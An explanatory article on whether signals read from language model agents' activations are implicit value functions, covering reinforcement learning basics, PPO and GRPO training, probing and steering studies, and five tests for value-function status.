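# Are internal progress signals in language model agents implicit value functions?

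## Value, advantage and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A central concept is the value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers have a separate network for this prediction. A deployed language model has no such component, but researchers can often use simple readouts of its internal activations to estimate how far a task has progressed or whether it is likely to succeed. They have begun to ask whether these signals are value functions that training produced without anyone designing them.

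A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the activations of two open-weight models during 22,714 such runs and trained simple classifiers on them. From the activations alone, the classifiers predicted well above chance whether the current code would pass the project's tests. They could also predict the outcome of later edits, up to roughly 25 steps before the agent made them.

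Suppose a classifier of this kind estimates an 80% chance of success halfway through a run. That figure may correspond to a quantity that the model itself computes and that affects what it does next. Or the classifier may derive it from information the model carries for other reasons, such as the text of the last error message or the kind of project it is working on. Determining whether the agent itself has an estimate of its prospects requires a precise definition of a value estimate.

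### States, actions and returns

At each step t, an agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from a point in the run to its end, often with later reward counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

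Chance enters through the policy and often through the environment as well, so one state can lead to many different returns. The state value V is their average, and the action value Q is their average once the next action is fixed:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The symbol E stands for the average over everything that may happen if the agent goes on following π. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities, or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

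A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value of a state always depends on the policy that will act from it. A half-finished repair has a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one, even if the files on disk are identical. Reinforcement learning also defines optimal value, the return that the best possible policy could expect. The two can differ greatly, since a state from which a perfect programmer would always succeed may have a value near zero for the agent actually in it.

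Values at neighbouring steps constrain one another. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course in reinforcement learning, explains the constraint in plain terms: a state is worth the reward one expects there plus the worth of wherever one lands next. In symbols, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

The equation holds on average. On any single step the two sides usually differ, and the gap is the prediction error, also known as the temporal difference (TD) error:

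δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A positive error means that things turned out better than the previous estimate implied. If V is exact, the errors that follow a given action average to that action's advantage, and the errors across all the actions the policy might take average to zero. An estimate that rises in most runs, regardless of their outcome, is therefore not an exact value function, even if it accurately tracks how much work has been done.

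### A language model as a policy

A language model can fit into this scheme in more than one way. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the finest-grained version, in which each action is one generated token and the state is all the text in the model's context before that token. The model is literally the policy, since it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

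For an agent that uses tools, units larger than a token are often more natural. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software agents, defines the state as the prompt plus the history of tool calls and their outputs, and the action as the next tool call. That call and its output are then appended to form the next state. *Agent-R1* (2025) likewise treats each round of interaction as one action, on the grounds that the token-level description suits a single response but is restrictive when the model interacts with an environment over many rounds.

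*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trouble to learning values across two kinds of transition. Within a response, the state grows by one token at a time, and the model's own choice fully determines the change. Between responses, a whole block of text arrives from outside. The paper argues that a network trained on both tends towards an average that fits neither well.

Whether a step is a token or a turn does not change what the agent is trying to achieve. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, consider an agent that receives one reward, on the last token of the whole run, with no discounting. They show that the token-level and turn-level descriptions then give the same return. The prediction errors also agree, because summing the errors over all the tokens of a turn cancels the intermediate values and leaves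 the turn-level error, which is the value after the turn minus the value before it, plus any reward. In 2,048 runs of a search agent, they found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in estimated value within a run. The estimates came from a network trained to estimate value, so this result is not direct evidence about the policy's activations.

Leaving out the discount is sensible for runs of this length. The coding runs that Silva and colleagues collected had a median of 36,000 tokens, and over that many tokens even a discount factor of 0.999 per token would shrink a final reward to less than a trillionth of its size. With γ = 1 and a final reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a state is the probability that the run will succeed if the model carries on from there. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul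 and Zou, 2026) defines the value of a partly written solution in the same way.

Value depends on what the agent is likely to do next, so it can differ from the current quality of the work. Code that fails every test can have a value of 0.9 if the agent has just located the fault and is about to correct it, while code that passes can have a lower value if the agent is likely to break it.

A coding agent's context does not include everything that affects its task. Whether a repair works, for example, may depend on a file the agent has not opened. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat their agents' tasks as partially observed and use the interaction history as an approximation of the state. Any value the model could compute is then an average over the possible states consistent with that history.

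### Estimating value

The direct way to estimate the value of a state is to start from it many times and average the returns, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate in reinforcement learning. This is unusually convenient for text, because putting the same tokens back into the context restores any intermediate state. *VinePPO* (2024), a training method for mathematical reasoning, estimates values this way, using extra completions from intermediate points. It is harder with agents, because restoring a state may also mean restoring files and any programs that were running.

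The estimates are unbiased but noisy. Luo and colleagues sampled 40 continuations for each candidate action in a simulated web shop. With that many samples and a pass-or-fail reward, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.11. A step that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points is therefore hard to tell from one that leaves it unchanged.

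Temporal difference learning avoids the wait for final outcomes. After each step it moves the estimate for the previous state a little way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the new state:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The bracket is the prediction error, and α is a step size. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a commuter who expects the drive home to take 30 minutes. After 25 minutes, the commuter is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25, for a total of 50. A temporal difference learner can start to move the original estimate towards 50 while still in the jam, whereas a Monte Carlo learner has to reach home before revising it.

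The drawback of temporal-difference learning is that it updates its estimates using its own other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. If the estimate for the new state is wrong, the error spreads to the estimate for the old one. Xu and colleagues used both approaches in the same study, training one readout of a model's activations by temporal differences and estimating the prediction error at each paragraph of a solution from sampled completions.

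### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 if its final code passes a set of hidden tests. The values below are invented for illustration. At the start, the agent would succeed on half of its attempts, so the value is 0.5.

| What happens | Value before | Value after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the file that contains the bug | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
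| It rewrites a shared function, and other tests break | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| It undoes the rewrite and reproduces the bug in isolation | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| It changes one line and submits; the hidden tests pass | 0.55 | run over, reward 1 | +0.45 |

The errors sum to 0.5, which is the return of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. If the last patch had failed, the final error would have been −0.55 and the sum −0.5. The derivation in *Temporal-Difference Learning* shows that the errors always sum to the return minus the starting value if the estimates stay fixed during the run, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

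For the same reason, the sum is not evidence that the values were right. Any four numbers in place of 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.55 would satisfy the identity. Good values are useful because they divide the total sensibly among the steps. Here they show the rewrite as a setback, even though the run succeeded.

### Training with and without a critic

Dividing credit this way is the main reason to estimate values during training. When a run succeeds, training should make its good actions more likely, but a single reward at the end does not identify which actions were good.

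Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, changes a policy in proportion to the estimated advantage of its actions while limiting how far any one update can go. To estimate advantages it uses a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate state value. The usual recipe, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the prediction errors from the current step onward and gives each later error less weight by a factor λ. With γ = 1:

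Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the bug-fixing run, the choice of λ determines whether the harmful rewrite gets a negative or positive advantage. At λ = 0 the advantage is −0.4, the rewrite's own prediction error. At λ = 0.5 it is about −0.11. At λ = 1 it is +0.4, because the run succeeded from a state with value 0.6. With a low λ, the estimate relies heavily on the critic, which reduces noise but lets the critic's mistakes into the update.

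Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several runs of the same task and compares their rewards. In the formulation of Wei and colleagues, every action in run i receives the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If half the group's runs succeed, every action in the successful run above gets an advantage of +1. The rewrite that broke the tests gets the same credit as the line that fixed the bug. Training distinguishes them only over many runs, because bad rewrites appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones. If all the runs succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy.

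Early work on training language models from human feedback relied mostly on PPO. After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached strong results with GRPO, open-source developers largely stopped using critics. Wei and colleagues report that these developers cited memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. The last complaint had some basis, as *VinePPO* had found that PPO's value predictions for a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model were biased compared with a ground-truth estimate.

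Critics have since partly come back into use. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report a recipe that matches or beats a group-based method on mathematical tasks while sampling one response per prompt instead of several. Wei and colleagues compared the approaches over more than 1,200 training runs, mostly on small control tasks, and found that neither was always better. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 agent runs, but the methods tied at 2,048.

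The GRPO training objective has no term that compares an activation with a return. If a model trained with GRPO has an estimate of its own prospects, the estimate is implicit, meaning that it arose because it helped the model predict text or choose actions, and that no designated output contains it.

Much the same is true, though less obviously, of many models trained with PPO, because the critic is largely separate from the policy. Li and colleagues start their critic from a pretrained language model and attach a separate output for value, and Qi and colleagues use their critic only during training. The critic may even see information that the policy lacks. Wei and colleagues gave theirs the grading tests and the target state in their terminal experiments, so its estimates drew on information that the agent could not access. The exceptions are models whose critic and policy share most of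 their network, where training does push value information into the activations that the policy uses.

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that training without a critic can still involve values. They study the backward pass, which calculates how each activation should have differed to improve the loss. In an idealised model where actions vary smoothly, they prove that the signal sent back to each state equals, on average, the gradient of V, the direction in which a change of state would most raise the expected return. Real tokens are discrete, which interrupts part of this signal, but attention provides another path. They bound the resulting error by a quantity that shrinks as the model's choices become more predictable. This may help to explain why GRPO works on long tasks. But the backward pass happens only in training, and a gradient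 is not an estimate of how much reward to expect. An agent fixing a bug has no critic or backward pass, so any value estimate must be in its ordinary activations.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model's hidden state is the vector of its activations at one token and one layer. In both models that Silva and colleagues studied, this vector has 2,048 entries. A probe is a small model trained to predict one quantity from hidden states. It is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

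Researchers choose linear probes for their simplicity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), following earlier work by Hewitt and Liang and by Belinkov, notes that a linear probe is simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task itself. A large network used as a probe might work out the answer from information that the model never combined. Researchers check for this with control tasks, training the same probe on arbitrary labels. A high score on those labels would show that the probe can fit almost anything.

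Silva and colleagues ran a check of this type by shuffling their labels, and their probes' performance fell to chance. This is evidence against errors in the procedure, but it is a weak test of what the probes detect. They evaluated the probes on tasks absent from the training data, where a probe trained on random labels is unlikely to score above chance whatever its capacity. Shuffling also can't show whether a probe detects the correctness of the code or something correlated with it, such as how easy the task is.

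The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe for full correctness in the study by Silva and colleagues reached 0.83. AUROC is useful when one outcome is much rarer than the other, but it depends heavily on the cases being compared.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor could ignore the content of the runs and score each one by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor correctly ranks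 the 81 pairs that combine a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and it ranks one pair incorrectly. The other 18 pairs come from within a single task and are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it is exactly 0.5 within either task. A within-task AUROC corrects for this by comparing only successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

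AUROC also depends only on the order of a probe's outputs, so halving every output leaves the score unchanged but changes the prediction errors computed from those outputs. A signal can therefore rank states very well and still be a poor estimate of value.

Prediction is only one of five tests that a signal has to pass to count fully as a value function. Even a well-calibrated probe that works within tasks would show only that the model's hidden state contains information that predicts success. A coding agent's hidden state carries traces of the latest test results, if only because the model has to write about them in its next sentence. A probe can use those traces to predict success even if the model itself computes no such prediction.

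Luo and colleagues found such a gap in a small navigation game. In 34% to 58% of the positions tested, depending on the model, their probe identified the best move from the hidden state while the model chose a worse one.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses what a probe reads. One way is steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. If a direction in the activations serves as the model's estimate of its prospects, steering along it should change the model's behaviour in ways that fit a higher or lower estimate. When Luo and colleagues steered along the direction their probe had found, the effects were limited and inconsistent, although another method of choosing the direction worked better.

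Intervention results also need careful interpretation. Xu and colleagues switched off the 1% of hidden-state entries that mattered most to their value probe, and the model's accuracy on math problems fell sharply. They caution that these entries may overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, in which case the drop might be only weak evidence about value in particular.

Negative results from probes are not conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a representation can affect behaviour even when a particular probe cannot decode it. The probe may read the wrong layer or token, or the model may encode the quantity in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover.

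## What an internal signal must do to be a value function

The claim that an agent has a value function can mean three things. On the information reading, the agent's activations contain enough information for an outside observer to estimate its expected return. On the estimate reading, the agent itself computes such an estimate and acts on it. On the critic reading, the agent also improves the estimate through prediction errors, as the critic in a reinforcement learning system does.

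Philosophers similarly distinguish information from representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, because the number of rings varies with age, but the tree doesn't use that information. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a state represents something only if later processing is sensitive to what the state is about.

Five tests help to determine which reading the evidence supports.

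| Test | What the signal must do | Readings that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecast this policy's return from this state, beyond what task difficulty and position in the text give | Information, estimate, critic |
| Consistency | Obey the Bellman equation from step to step, at least roughly | Estimate, critic |
| Dependence | Change when the goal or the policy changes and the observed situation does not | Estimate, critic |
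| Use | Move choices towards what it rates higher when a researcher alters it | Estimate, critic |
| Learning | Change in response to reward, through prediction errors | Critic |

### Prediction

Several other quantities tend to rise and fall with expected return, and a probe trained to predict success may detect any of them. The invented figures below illustrate how far these quantities can diverge in a coding agent's runs.

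| Situation | Share of work done | Usual success rate on the task | Current code correct | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten changes are finished, but the last needs a password the agent cannot get | 90% | 70% | Yes, so far | 0 |
| On an easy task, the agent has deleted a file that it probably cannot restore | 30% | 95% | No | 0.1 |
| On a hard task, the agent has just found the fault but has changed nothing yet | 20% | 10% | No | 0.8 |

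In ordinary data, most runs that are 90% complete succeed, as do most attempts at easy tasks, so a probe can score highly without measuring value. The test therefore requires the probe to outperform forecasts based on difficulty and position.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies controls of this kind to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn by imitation and are never trained to estimate success. Each moment of a successful run was given a target of 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left, and each moment of a failed run a target of zero. On new runs of familiar tasks, the share of time elapsed explained about 3% of the variation in this target, while the best linear probe on the robot policy π0.5 explained 74%. Among pairs of moments from the same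 task and timestep, π0.5 probes still put about 92% in the right order.

However, a probe on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that controls no robot, explained 69%. Most of the information was therefore available from the camera image without the policy's processing. This is good evidence for the information reading but little evidence for or against the other two. Zhang and colleagues call the signal "value-like" and do not claim that it satisfies the Bellman equation.

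Confidence in an answer is harder to separate from value because the two sometimes coincide. Once an answer is final and reward depends only on its correctness, well-calibrated confidence equals the value. Otherwise they can differ. An agent that doubts its answer but can easily check and correct it has low confidence and a high value. An agent that correctly concludes a task is impossible may be very confident, but its value is zero if only completing the task earns reward.

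A policy's value can also differ from its current strategy's chance of success. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines value as the likelihood that a model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals, but also gives the textbook definition, the expected discounted future reward of a policy. The two definitions differ for an agent that is about to notice its strategy is wrong and change it. The current strategy will probably fail, but the agent's value under the textbook definition may be high because the policy includes the change of strategy.

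Value is also distinct from good or bad feeling and from the emotional tone of a text. A model that is writing a tragedy well is in a high-value state even though its sentences are sad. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found that diverse evaluative judgments lie along one dominant dimension in the models it studied. A direction that separates successful runs from failing ones might therefore reflect general approval rather than an estimate of return.

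### Consistency

An exact value function has to agree with itself over time. With no discount and a reward of 1 for success, the value Vₜ is the probability of success given hₜ, everything that has happened up to step t. Several things may happen next, each leading to a new probability of success. Averaged over all of them, the new probability must equal the old one:

E[Vₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = Vₜ

If the agent could expect its next estimate to be higher, the present estimate would already be too low. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value, given its history, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

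The equation holds over all runs together, so it constrains how the signal may behave in successful and failed runs. Write Δ for the change from one step to the next. Then:

Vₜ · E[Δ | success] + (1 − Vₜ) · E[Δ | failure] = 0

Suppose the value is 0.8 and rises by an average of 0.05 in the runs that will succeed. It must then fall by an average of 0.20 in the runs that will fail, so that the average change across all runs is zero. A signal that rises on average in both groups cannot meet this condition, so it is not an undiscounted probability of success, although it may very accurately track the share of work done.

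The average in this check must include finished runs, counted as 1 if they succeeded and 0 if they failed. If successful runs tend to end early, the runs still going at step 50 will mostly be ones that are going badly, and the average over those runs alone will fall even if the value function is exact.

Zero expected change is necessary but far from sufficient. A signal that always equals 0.5 satisfies this condition, and so does the probability that the run will last more than 100 steps. A value function must also equal the actual reward when the run ends.

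Consistency is better judged by whether anything known beforehand predicts the signal's prediction errors than by how large those errors are. Even an exact value function can have large errors, because it should change a lot when an agent deletes an important file. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Jia and Zhou, 2021) shows that estimating a policy's value amounts to keeping a certain process a martingale. It also finds that the average squared prediction error is an unsuitable objective, because it approximates how much that martingale naturally fluctuates.

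*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the belief a language model expresses at the start of its reasoning predicts how that belief will change. A second model rates the belief at the start and end of the text, and the change is regressed on the starting belief. The slope should be zero for an ideal reasoner, but violations were widespread, with models moving further in the direction they already leaned. Because the study measures beliefs expressed in text, it does not settle whether activations behave the same way.

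The same regression would need two adjustments for an internal signal. If a progress signal rises by 0.01 at every step, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in the intercept. Probe noise can also produce a negative slope when the underlying estimate is consistent, because an accidentally high reading tends to be followed by a lower one.

A signal may also combine a predictable trend with a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) draws on the Doob decomposition, a theorem that splits a process of this kind uniquely into those two parts. In an agent, the trend could reflect steady advance through the task, and the martingale could reflect the response to good and bad news. A rising average would then show that the signal is not purely a success probability, but one component could still behave like one.

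Discounting complicates the matter further, because it allows a genuine value function to rise steadily. Suppose success is certain, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. At k steps before the rewarded step, the value is 0.9ᵏ:

| Steps before the reward | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1 |

The signal rises as the agent progresses, even though the agent learns nothing new on the way. Every prediction error is zero because each value equals 0.9 times the next. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with dopamine signals that ramp up as an animal approaches a reward.

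Discounted value still differs from progress in two ways. In a run that is certain to fail, discounted value stays at zero while the share of work done keeps growing. Before any reward arrives, discounted value also grows on average in proportion to its current level, here by about 11% per step, whereas a progress bar for a ten-step task gains the same amount each step. Researchers should choose the discount before they look at the data, because otherwise they can find one that roughly fits almost any rising curve.

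### Dependence

The signal must depend on the agent's task as well as its situation. An agent that finds a badly broken program may be unlikely to succeed if the task is to repair it, but very likely to succeed if the task is to list its faults. If the signal stays the same when the instruction changes, it tracks the condition of the program rather than the agent's chance of success.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran this test on π0.5. They call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe can read it on ordinary data, and strongly decodable if a probe can still read it correctly after the inputs it depends on change. Their first probe predicted the fraction of a run remaining with an R² of 0.95. They then kept the images the same and changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. The probe's output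 hardly changed, even though the robot had made no progress with the apple.

A second probe did respond to the new instruction, but its training data included examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. Its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33. The activations evidently contain information about both the scene and the instruction. It is less clear whether the policy itself combines them into an estimate of progress, since the training labels may have taught the probe to do so.

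Changing a prompt also changes the text, so a signal that shifts with the prompt might only reflect the new words. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training a second probe on a separate text encoder that read the same conversations. The main probe predicted which tasks the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B would choose. It rated benign tasks above harmful ones by default, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The text-encoder probe still favoured the benign tasks. This is better evidence that a signal can depend on the persona, but the signal here tracked which tasks the model preferred, not how likely it was to succeed at them.

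The effect of changing the policy is harder to test. If two models receive the same half-finished repair, the stronger one should assign it a higher value, but we can't simply apply a probe fitted to one model's activations to another's. A reader of *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the preference project, suggested training probes on each model's activations to predict each model's preferences, then checking whether a model's activations are most informative about its own preferences. The same design would work with success rates in place of preferences.

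### Use

If an agent acts on a value estimate, changing the estimate should change its choices. The intervention has to change the difference in estimated value between the options being compared. Raising every option's estimated value by the same amount should not change which one the agent picks, although it might affect whether the agent continues or gives up.

Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of another. The probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to about 0.99 at the strongest positive one. A random direction had no effect. The methods they tried did not produce a similar swing in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, even though their probe predicted that model's preferences well.

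Even a large effect can have more than one explanation. Another reader of the earlier post proposed that the direction might represent how likely a passage is to appear in the answer, rather than how desirable it is. The reply was that the probe is applied to each task on its own, with no alternative present. That answers the objection for the probe's predictions, but less clearly for steering, where both tasks are in the prompt. A convincing intervention would also change behaviour in settings where the most salient option is not the most valued one.

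For robots the evidence is weaker. Bhardwaj and colleagues increased the progress signal at the first layer of π0.5, but probes at later layers detected no increase, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They had steered along the direction that failed the instruction swap, so another direction might still work.

Researchers sometimes use a probe to choose among a model's actions, which differs from the model using the signal itself. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 candidate movements from π0.5, tried each in a simulator and used their probe to help choose among them. On one task, success rose from 26.7% with the policy's default choice to 44.3%. The selection procedure also used the simulator's reward and checked for immediate success. More importantly, π0.5 did not use the probe's output, so the result cannot show that it acts on an estimate of its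 own.

### Learning

Value estimates change constantly during a run, even without learning. When tests fail, the agent enters a worse state, and the same value function gives a lower number. Learning changes the function itself, so the agent would give a different estimate if it returned to an earlier state.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes how credit for a reward spreads to earlier actions in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating action values. A high reward first raises the estimated value of the action just before it. The next time the program reaches that point, the higher estimate produces a positive prediction error for the preceding action, so that action's estimated value rises too. A signal that learns in this way should change most after surprising rewards and hardly at all after fully expected ones,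 and with repetition the changes should reach earlier steps in the sequence.

A language model's weights are usually fixed after deployment. Researchers can compare versions saved during training, or look for learning within a single context that includes rewards. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that in ordinary training the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it doesn't affect that processing. But a model can respond directly to past rewards in its context.

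A signal can increase after training on rewarded behaviour without passing this test. GRPO estimates the value at the start of a task as the average reward of a group of runs, but it calculates that average from the sampled rewards, not from the model's activations. It can therefore make rewarded actions more likely without using the signal, and the change in the signal could be a by-product. The evidence has to show that this change depends on the difference between the reward and the signal's prediction.

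### Accounts of evaluative representation

The prediction and use tests closely resemble criteria that philosophers apply to representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three conditions proposed by Harding. A pattern of activations must bear information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. For value, misrepresentation would mean overestimating or underestimating the agent's prospects. A useful experiment would be to find states where the signal is wrong and see whether behaviour follows the signal or the agent's true prospects. The paper rejects misrepresentation as a requirement, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular domain.

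Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one that represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, as opposed to a descriptive property. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. The two are harder to tell apart when a description happens to track value. In an example from the earlier post, a system represents "this action leads to food". That representation would correlate well with what a hungry animal prefers, but however accurate it was, it would still be only a description.

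Butlin proposes two conditions that a state must meet to evaluate something. The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad the thing is. The output condition is that the state motivates actions that imply an evaluation, such as continuing an activity, avoiding a place or learning to pursue a similar outcome. A state that makes an animal turn left at a junction purely from past conditioning does not meet the output condition, because turning left implies no evaluation of the junction. Butlin tentatively adds that evaluative states feed into further cognition rather than causing actions directly.

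Two well-known systems, AlphaGo and DQN, differ under these conditions. AlphaGo, which beat leading human Go players, had a network that evaluated possible future positions and influenced its choice of moves. Butlin treats the network's outputs as candidates for the kind of state that, if conscious, would be a pleasant or unpleasant experience. DQN's action values are more like feelings of motivation, since they are the final result of evaluating an action. The distinction matters for language models because activations that favour an action may be little more than the policy's decision to take it.

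Neither verdict depends on continued learning, and AlphaGo's network qualifies during play even though it receives no reward signal then. Butlin's conditions therefore fit the estimate reading best. They are looser than the five tests because they do not require the state to satisfy the Bellman equation.

### Whether the tests are too demanding

One objection is that a standard PPO critic would fail several of these tests, yet it is still called a value function. *VinePPO* found that such critics can be badly biased, and the policy does not use its critic when choosing actions. Part of the answer is that engineers name a critic for what they trained it to estimate, whereas a signal nobody designed can only be classified by what it does. Even so, an internal signal should not have to be more accurate than a network built for the purpose, so a critic trained on the same runs is a sensible benchmark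 for prediction and consistency.

Researchers may also test for the wrong quantity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may use a different measure of action value from the one constructed for the study. They therefore test only whether the signal ranks better actions above worse ones, assuming that any reasonable measure would give the same order. This makes the prediction test fairer but rules out the consistency test, because a ranking alone does not determine the prediction errors.

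The meaning of a failed test also depends on the results of the others. If a signal changes with the goal and controls the agent's choices but forecasts success poorly, it is most naturally read as a bad value estimate, much as an overconfident person still has expectations. A signal that forecasts success well but has no effect on behaviour under any intervention supports only the information reading.

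## Whether a good policy already contains a value function

One argument from the mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to make probes unnecessary. A model that reliably picks good actions must somehow distinguish them from bad ones, so its choices should already encode how much reward each action leads to. The argument has four steps:

1. Training maximises expected reward minus a penalty, either for being too predictable or for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.
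2. Training comes close to the best possible policy for that objective.
3. Under the best policy, an action's probability depends on its value in a known way.
4. The model's probabilities therefore reveal its values.

The link between value and probability is a theorem, but whether real training meets the other conditions is an empirical question. Even if it does, the probabilities contain less information than a full value function.

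### From values to probabilities

With no penalty, the best policy always takes the action with the highest value. Its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore analyse an objective that adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. A temperature λ sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

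Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where both sums run over the actions. The solution makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ

with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are "soft" values, which include the entropy bonuses as well as the rewards. They are also optimal values, not those of the policy that training actually produced.

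Language-model training more often penalises distance from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the actions the trained policy takes. The same calculation then gives

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. After training, the model chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%. A is still three times as likely, but B has the higher advantage, at +0.09 against −0.02, because the advantage depends on how much training raised or lowered each action's probability. Unlike ordinary advantages, these advantages do not average exactly to zero, because V includes the penalty.

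### What the policy leaves open

If two actions have values of 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the best policy chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. If the values are 12 and 11, the probabilities are the same, because V also rises by 10 and the gap between each action's value and V doesn't change. We can therefore work out from the policy which action is better and by how much, but not whether the run is going well.

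Reward shaping is the general form of this ambiguity. The term refers to adding extra rewards during training to guide the learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one kind of extra reward never changes the optimal policy:

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential and leaves the advantages unchanged. Setting Φ to −10 in that state turns 2 and 1 into 12 and 11. With no discounting, the agent loses 10 on arriving and gains 10 on leaving. Apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

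Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for the entropy-regularised case. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and those values correct. In an environment with n states and k actions, a reward function has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n numbers correspond to the values of the n states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

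Watching an agent learn does not necessarily reveal whether it receives shaping rewards or started with informed action values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function with one whose initial action values are based on the same function. Both make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

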